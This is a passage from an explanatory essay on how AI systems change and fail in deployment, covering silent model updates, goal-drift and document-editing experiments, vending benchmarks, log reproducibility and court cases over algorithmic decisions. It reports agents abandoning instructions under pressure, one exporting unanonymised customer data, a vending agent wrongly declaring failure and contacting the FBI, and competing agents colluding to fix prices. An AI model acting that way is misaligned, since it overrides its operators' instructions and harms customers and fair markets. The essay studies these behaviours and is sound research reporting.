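Here the model reduced illness by 30 cases in 1,000, a change of −0.03, and a tenth of the patients had an alert, so the formula gives 0.20 − (−0.03 / 0.10) = 0.50. The −0.03 is hard to find because no record shows who would have fallen ill without treatment. To estimate it, a hospital must assume that it has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. Hospitals could instead withhold the alerts for randomly chosen patients, but this might endanger those patients. Ansari and colleagues tested the correction only in simulations.

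The bias can also go the other way. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are both part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in 2026. The alert could then appear correct partly because it led to those orders. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that switching versions had little effect of this kind.

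### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving a model questions whose answers they already know. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each version 500 prime and 500 non-prime numbers and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

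Many people took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had declined. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article from AI as Normal Technology, replied that the paper had measured behaviour, not capability. All the test numbers in that first version were prime. When the critics tried 500 numbers that weren't, they found that GPT-4 had mostly answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, whatever the number, so it had been guessing both times.

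Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, which are not prime, and the large drop remained. The two sides probably disagree because they chose different composites. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, including even numbers and multiples of five. The March version could recognise some of these easy cases. It got about 70% of the composites right, so it was doing more than guessing, but it may still have been unable to test whether a harder number was prime.

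A second maths test supports the critics' distinction more clearly. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count certain numbers in a range and to think step by step, its accuracy fell from 84% in March to 35% in June. Without that instruction, it scored 27% in March and 32% in June. By June, GPT-4 had largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer had shrunk from more than 2,000 characters to 10.

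GPT-4's score on the code test fell mostly because its formatting changed. In March, 52% of its programs ran and passed their tests exactly as delivered, compared with 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in quotation marks meant for display, which stopped the programs from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but a company that fed its answers straight into other software would still have seen most of them fail, a problem its engineers would have noticed quickly.

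Other results changed much less. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell from 87% to 82%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at about 54%. Chen and colleagues also checked how much GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions varied by chance. Between two runs of the same version, 3% of answers differed for March and 7% for June. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed, so most of that difference was not due to chance.

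### Changes behind an unchanged name

OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately, so customers could tell them apart. A change is harder for an organisation to notice if its supplier keeps the model's name the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect such changes.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some suppliers let customers see the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The test sends the letter "x" and records these numbers for the first token of the reply. They vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average several readings from each period and calculate

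S = the average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The method then shuffles the readings between the two periods many times. If the shuffled readings almost never give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 US cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single additional training step.

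Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. An endpoint is one supplier's service for one model. They detected 36 likely changes across the 147 endpoints from Fireworks, Lambda, Azure, Crusoe, Nebius and Chutes, so at least 111 of those endpoints showed no change.

But the researchers tracked each of these endpoints for only about two and a half months on average. They found the 36 changes over a combined 31 years of tracking, which is a little more than one change per endpoint per year. If changes happen at random at that rate, a customer who relies on one endpoint for a year has roughly a two in three chance of at least one change. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter return their probabilities, and suppliers that hide them may behave differently.

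This method is good at detecting when and how often a model changed, but it can't identify the cause, because new hardware and new training can change the measurements in the same way. Many of the changes it detects may also make no difference to users. If the claims office had run such a test, it could have learned of its supplier's new version within a day or so, but it would still have had to find the misread invoices itself.

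In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models act as a venture capital fund and decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. By September 2026, suppliers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used.

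The fourth model was still available under the same name. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Facchini calls this version drift, meaning that the supplier changes how it runs a model but keeps the name. Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025 would be another example. Facchini uses "product drift" for cases where the supplier replaces or retires the model.

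The direction of the bias didn't change: founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, including those with replacement models. An old audit would therefore have correctly identified the bias but misstated its size. Suppliers promised anywhere from no notice to six months, and they broke their promise in both cases Facchini could check, so an organisation can't count on much warning before it needs a new audit. The study is a single-author preprint about imaginary start-ups. Its finding about a model that kept its name is based on one model measured twice, a year apart, so it can't show when the change happened.

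Other evidence of silent changes is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which a date-stamped version of GPT-4o evaluated the behaviour of AI agents. A measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The statistics show that the two batches differ, but a fault in the test software could also produce exactly zero every time.

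*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to newer versions. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also criticises such studies, including Chen and colleagues', for not stating the smallest change they could reliably detect. If a test can detect only changes of ten percentage points or more, a study could find "no change" even though the error rate had risen from 2% to 8%.

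Researchers can run all these tests only on models they can query. They can't send test claims through the insurer's full system, which has its own instructions, repair-price tool and payment rules. The tests can therefore show that a rented model changed, but not how many customers lost money as a result.

### AI agents with steady scores

Pandey, whose paper on agents in production includes the case of the failing service that supplied default data, tried to work out which common measures would catch such problems. He considered accuracy, along with ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare a text with a reference answer, and AgentBench and MT-Bench, which test agents and conversations. Pandey lists seven kinds of failure:

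| Failure | Example | Common measures that would give a partial or late signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | An agent picks the wrong customer record, and every later step is consistent with it | Accuracy, AgentBench |
| Silent tool failure | A tool returns old or default data instead of an error | None |
| Loss of variety | A system's outputs narrow to a few patterns | None |
| Inconsistent channels | The same request gets different decisions on the website and through other software | MT-Bench |
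| Wrong explanation | A correct decision comes with a false reason | None |
| Shortcuts under load | A busy system skips steps to answer in time | Accuracy |
| Wrong target | Clicks rise while the content becomes less useful | None |

The table records Pandey's judgement of what each measure would detect. He didn't run the test sets on failing systems, and he gives his own set of measures the top rating on all seven failures. The examples come from systems that he says handled about a billion events a day, but he provides no production data.

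One recommendation system began to show people the same kind of content repeatedly. Its accuracy looked healthy and clicks stayed level, but people's visits became shorter. The team confirmed the problem after one to two weeks by counting how many different creators appeared in each visit. The problem didn't show up in the accuracy figures because accuracy scores each recommendation separately, and a person who likes each football video may not want forty in a row.

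Pandey then simulated such a collapse over five weeks, with 100 outputs a week. The number of content categories fell from 20 to 8 and then to 3, while accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%. But Pandey set the accuracy himself, so the simulation illustrates that accuracy can stay flat while variety falls, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

His simplest measure, the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, clearly showed the collapse, falling from 0.20 to 0.03. Another was entropy, which is high when outputs are spread evenly across categories. Pandey says that entropy gives early warning, but in his simulation it started at 0.97, dipped to 0.90 in the third week and returned to a healthy reading of 0.97 in the fourth, when only eight of the original 20 categories were left. The figures suggest that he divided entropy by the maximum possible for the categories still in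 use. If he had divided by the maximum for all 20, the result would have been about 0.68 in the fourth week and 0.32 in the fifth, instead of 0.97 and 0.87.

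## Controlled experiments on AI agents in long tasks

Researchers can give a real model a long task, leave it alone and see whether its work gets worse, whereas Pandey simulated a decline. They can also change one condition at a time, which an insurer can hardly do with live claims.

### A hundred steps at 99%

The usual reason to expect trouble is arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets 100 steps right is

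0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Nearly two runs in three would then contain at least one error, although every single step looks reliable.

Steps are independent if a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Steps often aren't independent, and the true figure can then be higher or lower than 37%. Suppose the insurer gives an agent its large claims, which take 100 steps each. One claim in a hundred arrives in a format the agent can't read, and the agent gets every step of that claim wrong and every step of the others right. It still averages 99% per step, but 99% of the claims are flawless. Suppose instead that every claim includes one calculation the agent always gets wrong, and it gets every other step right. Its average is again 99%, but no claim is flawless.

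Agents may also repair their own mistakes. If this agent corrects half of its mistakes, the chance of a correct result increases to about 61%. But if its error rate rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the chance of a run with no errors falls to 13%. Only an experiment can show which of these descriptions fits a real agent.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well models preserve a document through repeated editing. Writing the correct answer to every edit would have taken too long, so the researchers used edits that a second instruction could reverse. In one case, a model split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts.

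The researchers ran ten such pairs of edits on each document and scored the result against the original. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, recipes and music notation. The table gives scores out of 100 for five models. Its last column compounds the loss from the first pair of edits, assuming every later pair destroyed the same share.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, by the compounding sum |
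|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | Under 1 |

The top three models lost about a quarter of the score on average, and the 19 models together lost half. All 19 still did better than the sum predicts.

One reason is that the damage was uneven. Many rounds left the document almost intact, and about 80% of the loss came from rounds that each lost at least 10 points. In 13.9% of runs, GPT-5.4 had such a loss in the first pair of edits. If every later pair had carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 55% did. Some documents were presumably easy for the model throughout. The researchers also had to reuse edits on most documents, which makes the rounds even less independent.

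For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 can lower the score a lot, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the text is wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, and a wrong amount in a ledger is probably harder to spot than a missing page.

This experiment isolates one mechanism, in which an agent reuses an early error as a fact. Each edit took place in a new session with fresh instructions, and only the file carried over, so the model never saw its earlier behaviour. If the third edit changed a $140 payment to $410, the model received $410 at the fourth edit with nothing marking it as a mistake. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that in agents generally, one flawed step near the start can spread through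 later steps and surface only at the end. They do not measure this, but Laban and colleagues' scores show that a damaged file is enough to produce large losses.

The damage showed little sign of speeding up. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score dropped below 60, but edits 10 to 50 caused two to three times as much damage as edits 50 to 100.

Other conditions made more difference. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored about 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000. Removing related files that the edits didn't need raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. The same change added 0.4 points after two edits, so a short test would have missed most of the effect. Giving four models tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average.

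Programming was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Across all 52 fields, even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98 in only 11.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the experiment a stress test and points out that commercial systems often check the work between steps. The set-up around a model can affect its results. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) compared ways of converting legislation into a structured format. A single agent that kept everything in one long session had the widest spread of scores. A pipeline that saved its progress and passed it between several agents removed most of the very poor results, although dividing up the work may have helped as much as saving progress.

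### Why an agent might abandon its instructions

An agent working in a single long session faces other risks. Its context, the text it reads before each step, keeps growing. The original instructions become a smaller part of that text, which could weaken their influence. The agent's past actions take up more of it, and because a language model tends to continue patterns, the agent may repeat them even when a different action would be better. Emails and documents in the context may also contain arguments for a competing goal.

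In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these influences in a simulated investment firm. An agent managed a portfolio in quarterly steps and had a single goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its holdings low. One group of shares served that goal and another served the competing goal of profit, so the agent couldn't pursue both. It received messages from unhappy pension funds and news of more profitable rivals, but never an order to change its goal.

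The researchers tested four models with 20 random variations each, and compared every run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share with pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure, drift is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero.

When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift reached between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most. Drift fell sharply once the researchers added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions.

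In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps as a means to its real goal of low emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in how it invested new money in any of 240 runs. Models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

To test dilution, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the instructions could not by itself explain the drift. But a long run of identical tokens is easy to ignore, and the result may not hold for months of relevant correspondence.

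To test imitation, the agent's past replies were replaced with random text, while the incoming messages were kept. Drift rose with the number of random replies, as would be expected if the agent copies itself, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies random text can't trade at all, and the formula counts that as severe drift even though the agent isn't pursuing another goal.

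A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found better evidence for imitation. They ran newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times each in the same simulated firm, for 30 steps under pressure. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

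The instructions and the type of pressure were the same as before, so the inherited history must have made the difference. That history included both a record of bad decisions and a portfolio full of the wrong shares. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. This was partly due to the wording of the instructions, as GPT-5 mini recovered reliably only when told explicitly that the budget included shares it already held.

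Models can also continue their past behaviour even when their instructions no longer call for it. After the agent had sought profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed its instructions to low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length before acting, it usually switched to the new goal.

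Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was instructed to put insured patients first while messages urged it to go by medical need. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini returned to these instructions. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

If the provider updated the model in the middle of a long case, the insurer would face a similar handover. The new model would receive the old model's mistakes as part of the file and might continue them, even if it would not have made them itself.

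#### Pressure with and without a long history

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pressure in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Three programming agents each completed a set of 12 tasks ten times, in random order, under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In half the experiments, comments in the code contained arguments against the instruction. The other half used the same tasks without those comments.

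GPT-5 mini obeyed an instruction to leave customer data identifiable when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time with them. Told to put speed ahead of repeated security checks, it obeyed at first under pressure, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke instructions unless the comments were present.

These violations depart from what the organisation told the agent to do, though many engineers would approve of them because the agent was protecting privacy or security against a doubtful instruction. Grok Code Fast 1's violation was more worrying because it exported customer data without anonymising it after complaints in comments about lost accuracy.

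The comparison shows that pressure matters more than the number of tasks alone. It can't fully separate the two, because an agent that has completed nine tasks under pressure has also read the arguments in all nine. In one set of experiments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also broke instructions more often over time without pressure, but a second model that looked for deliberate violations found none there, so those agents may have failed to follow the instruction unintentionally.

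### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine, a task closer to ordinary business than switching between two opposed goals. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and instruct a second agent to refill the machine. It could see only its most recent 30,000 tokens, but it could keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person did the same job for five hours.

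Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the person. In its worst run, it finished with $476, less than it started with.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if a delivery had arrived before it had. It told the second agent to stock products that weren't there, then wrongly concluded from ten days without sales that the business had failed, and announced that it was closing down. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Each action made some sense if its earlier assumptions were true, and checking the delivery date would have prevented all of them.

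Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the moment the agent's context filled up, which suggests that forgotten instructions were not the main cause. With five runs per model, they could have missed a modest link.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later, harder version of the test, which lasts a full simulated year and includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In a round reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. That is about five times what Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved, but the ratio doesn't measure progress because the tests differed in length, scoring method and whether the models had competitors.

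The agents in that round could email each other, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The score is the bank balance, so successful price-fixing would raise the score. A higher balance therefore shows that an agent has become better at making money, but not that its owner would approve of its methods.

It is also unclear how much skill the job requires. *AutoVend* (2026), a separate benchmark in which agents manage vending operations, compared five agents with a method that controls stock by fixed rules, and four of them did worse than that method.

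Futurism describes a real shop, a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where one AI agent ran the business and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. This was a single trial with older models and no comparison, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

### The figures in "Agent Drift"

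*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) makes much larger claims about long-running agents. It reports that nearly half of them could drift, and that drift could cut the task success rate by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. Both figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, in which Rath modelled agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models. Rath did not measure any running system. The paper's list of limitations obscures this because it refers to data from financial companies and to observation periods of 18 months, although those months were also simulated.

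Rath measures drift with an Agent Stability Index:

index = 0.30 × consistency of responses + 0.25 × use of tools + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural limits

Each of the index's four parts is the average of three measures, such as how similar the answers to equivalent requests are, or how often agents agree. Rath scales every measure from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and uses an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline. An agent counts as drifting when its index falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. For example, parts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give an index of 0.765, just above the threshold.

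Rath gives no derivation for the weights, and a different choice could change whether the same agent counts as drifting. One of the 12 measures is the rate of human intervention, so the finding that drifting systems need about three times as many interventions as stable ones is partly true by construction. The very low p-values don't strengthen the results, since a simulation can produce a significant difference whenever its designer builds one in and runs it often enough.

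A more basic problem is that the index rewards consistency, even when an agent is consistently wrong. The claims model that misread every deposit invoice in the same way would have looked perfectly consistent, and an agent that learned to read them correctly would have lost points for changing.

In Rath's simulation, drift also accelerates as interactions accumulate, whereas in Laban and colleagues' experiment, which used real models, the loss slowed. The two measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to treat Rath's curve as a forecast.

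### Newer models and months of use

The effects shrank where researchers repeated the same test with newer models. In the simulated investment firm, drift under direct pressure almost disappeared between GPT-4o mini and the models of late 2025, and the remaining drift comes mainly from inherited histories and changes of goal. In the document test, the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, with 16 months between the tested versions. Neither test included Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which may well do better.

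An experiment can find no drift even when an agent sometimes drifts. An agent that drifts in a quarter of its runs would still show no drift in a set of ten runs about one time in eighteen. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs without drift can't exclude a drift rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would complete 240 runs without drifting about one time in eleven.

The experiments are also short. A run of the original vending test took five to ten hours, however many days it simulated. During a run, nobody changed the law, replaced the model without notice or found a new use for it, though measurements of deployed systems suggest such changes are common. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are unlikely to face such a stark choice between two goals or such persistent pressure.

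Real work can also be easier than the test. The insurer's original system handles each small claim separately, so it has no growing history to imitate. The results on goal drift therefore barely apply to it, though they would matter if the insurer had an agent manage one long case over several months. The document results apply more widely, because even a system that starts fresh with every claim may rewrite the same customer file twenty times.

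## Reconstructing why a decision was made

In an experiment, researchers can keep every message an agent reads and writes, but a claims office that has to explain an old refusal can use only what its software happened to store.

Suppose that in February a customer of the invented insurer claimed £640 for a burst pipe under her kitchen sink. The model refused the claim, and the letter said that the damage had built up gradually, which her policy excludes. In October she complains and asks why. Her complaint raises four questions:

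- What happened? Someone has to establish which documents the model read, which version it was, what instructions it had and whether a clerk looked at the result.
- Can it be repeated? Given the same claim again, the same system might refuse it or might pay.
- What caused it? Something in the claim or the system made the difference between refusal and payment.
- Was it justified? The pipe either burst or leaked for months, and the policy either covered the damage or didn't.

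If an insurer's AI system refuses a customer's claim over a split pipe, and refuses it again when someone replays the decision, the system is consistent but may still be wrong. A plumber who kept the pipe could show that the insurer owes her money without anyone examining the model. The insurer needs to know whether the refusal was justified before it can pay her, and it needs to know the cause to find other customers affected by the same problem.

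### Secret calculations in court

American courts have faced these questions with much simpler software. In 2011 Idaho's health department cut the care budgets of some adults with developmental disabilities who lived outside institutions and received Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and a program calculated a budget from the answers. For one woman, the program started from a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and continued through the remaining fields.

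A formula like this always gives the same result for the same answers, so anyone who has it can change one answer and see how much the result changes. The people whose budgets fell didn't have it. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented them, says Idaho called the formula a trade secret until the judge ordered the state to disclose it, a couple of weeks after the lawsuit began.

In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Chief Judge Winmill describes what the lawsuit then revealed. The department had started with 3,512 participants' records, but its statistical software could use only 733, about a fifth. One discarded record gave a budget of $24 million. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants, but nobody had counted them, and the department had skipped the yearly recalculation that it knew the tool needed. Staff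 had once reviewed budgets by hand and raised 62% of those they reconsidered, but the department had since abolished that review.

An appeal was a poor substitute. Each budget depended partly on scores that an assessor copied by hand from a booklet of about 20 pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but couldn't use it at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright and wanted the questions kept confidential. A participant who had spotted an addition error therefore couldn't prove it. When a manager turned down a request for a higher budget, the participant was told of the decision but not the reason.

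Winmill ruled that the unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He gave the department 90 days to submit plans for regular testing, for using the booklet in appeals and for written standards. He also rejected the department's third attempt at a notice explaining budget cuts. The form let an assessor tick one box to say she had "observed or verified" a change in a participant's abilities. If she had relied on another person's comments, the participant needed to know that to dispute them.

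The state also tried to withhold information about a later assessment tool, but the court refused to allow it in 2023, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS, which compared their pupils' progress in tests with the state average. Even the district couldn't see how SAS calculated the score. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014, as Education Week (2017) reports. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers could not recalculate their own. The teachers' expert couldn't recalculate them either, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could.

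The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) compares the teachers with two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because a description of the laboratory's methods could not substitute for a second test.

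Each teacher's score also depended on the others, so correcting one would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone's rating. To check her own score, a teacher would have needed the test results of other teachers' pupils as well.

The judge treated whether a score was calculated correctly as a separate question from whether it measures good teaching. He let the teachers' claim about the calculation go ahead but dismissed their claim that the method was irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. The district settled in October 2017, before any trial, agreeing to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the AFT, a national teachers' union.

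Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2025 a federal judge in California let older applicants join an age discrimination claim and ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features. Without that list, a rejected applicant might not know whether one of those features had been involved.

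### Piecing together what happened

To reconstruct why it refused the burst pipe claim, the insurer needs the form, photographs and invoice as the model received them, and everything the model looked up. The insurer deleted all of that after 90 days. In October it still has the refusal letter and a line in its payments system, but it has no record of whether a clerk opened the photographs before confirming the refusal.

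An organisation can struggle to reconstruct a decision even if it has kept every record. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an invented bank whose AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank wants to know which version was live, which prompt and settings it used and who approved them. The information is spread across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails. They say this is common in current deployments but give no count.

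At the insurer, several companies and teams would each hold part of the record of a decision. The insurer logs it under the claim number, the model's supplier logs it under a request number, and the repair-price tool might record neither. If nobody linked these entries in February, someone has to match them by time in October. With 3,000 claims in a ten-hour day, an average of five arrive each minute, so many entries will look like a match.

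The logs themselves may be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of language models on invented financial cases and reports faults in the records. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the log doesn't show which decisions are defaults. When a case produced different decisions in different runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tool results empty, so the records were poorest for the cases that most needed explaining. The logs also gave one setting as zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had never specified it. An investigator with only these logs would have had little reason to suspect these faults.

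Agents that remember earlier work need a longer record. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. If the insurer's agent had noted in December that this customer "tends to report slow leaks", that note might have decided her claim in February. A log of February's documents would not contain the note, so the office would also have to store the agent's memory as it was on the day of the decision.

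### Running the decision again

Even after restoring every document, the insurer still needs the model that read them. Suppliers had retired two of the four models in Facchini's audit of start-up funding within a year, so the insurer can't assume that the version it used in February still exists in October. If it runs a model on its own computers, it has to store the exact file because, as Khatchadourian points out, a local model can change while its name stays the same.

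The documents and tools around the model change too. Since February, the insurer may have rewritten its policy, and the other team may have fixed the tax error in the repair-price tool. If the model looks up today's policy and price, the result shows how the office would treat the claim now. To reconstruct the February decision, the office has to supply the stored results of the February lookups. Even this can fail, because the model may look up something it didn't look up then, and there will be no stored result for it.

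#### Different answers to the same question

A model can also give different answers to the same request, partly by design. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, so the same request should get the same reply.

In practice it often doesn't. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, name two causes: numerical effects and the way servers group requests into batches. Computer chips round their results, so the order of an addition can change the total. Imagine a chip that keeps only three significant digits:

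(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line the chip rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice, losing both fours. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of such calculations. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order of the additions. Usually the difference has no effect. But if "refuse" and "pay" are almost equally likely, a tiny change can make the other word more likely, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from that word. The outcome of a borderline claim could then depend on how many other requests reached the server at the same time.

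Khatchadourian's runs show how large the variation can be. The agents handled two kinds of invented case: alerts about suspicious transactions, which they triaged, and faulty data. Khatchadourian measured the share of cases in which all runs agreed on the decision, on the tools used, and on their exact order.

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tools | Same tools in the same order |
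|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini Flash, alerts | 3 | 68% | 88% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

The outputs of Gemini Flash and GPT-OSS varied even though the requests set the temperature to zero. The requests to Claude Sonnet 4 left the setting out, so it ran at its supplier's default and its results provide little evidence about how it behaves at zero temperature.

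The models also can't be ranked from these figures, because some had more chances to disagree with themselves. Khatchadourian gives the arithmetic for a model that chooses one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that *k* independent runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

With three runs that is 73%, and with eight it is about 43%, though the model is the same.

On the faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 often reached the same decision through different steps. In one case with a negative trade price, all three runs ended with the label "quarantine", but the agent called a tool that passes the case to a person only in the first run. An office that stored only the label would see three identical results and would not know whether anyone had been told. GPT-OSS did the opposite in three of the alert cases, using the same tools in the same order every time but reaching different decisions.

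Whether such a difference matters depends on the work. Mandl and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which properties of a result the next step relies on and comparing only those. In their notation, two results *y* and *y*′ are equivalent if π(*y*) = π(*y*′), where π picks out the relevant properties. For the insurer, these might be whether the claim is paid, the amount and the policy clause cited. Two letters with different wording would then count as the same decision only if all three matched.

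An organisation can also restrict the agent so that its behaviour varies less. Mandl and colleagues cite a study by Dhage of agents in regulated tasks, in which forcing the agent to use particular tools, or checking only its final output, had mixed effects. Most set-ups became fully reproducible once the software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool ran. This helps with future claims, but it can't reconstruct a decision the office has already made.

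### Replaying from the saved record

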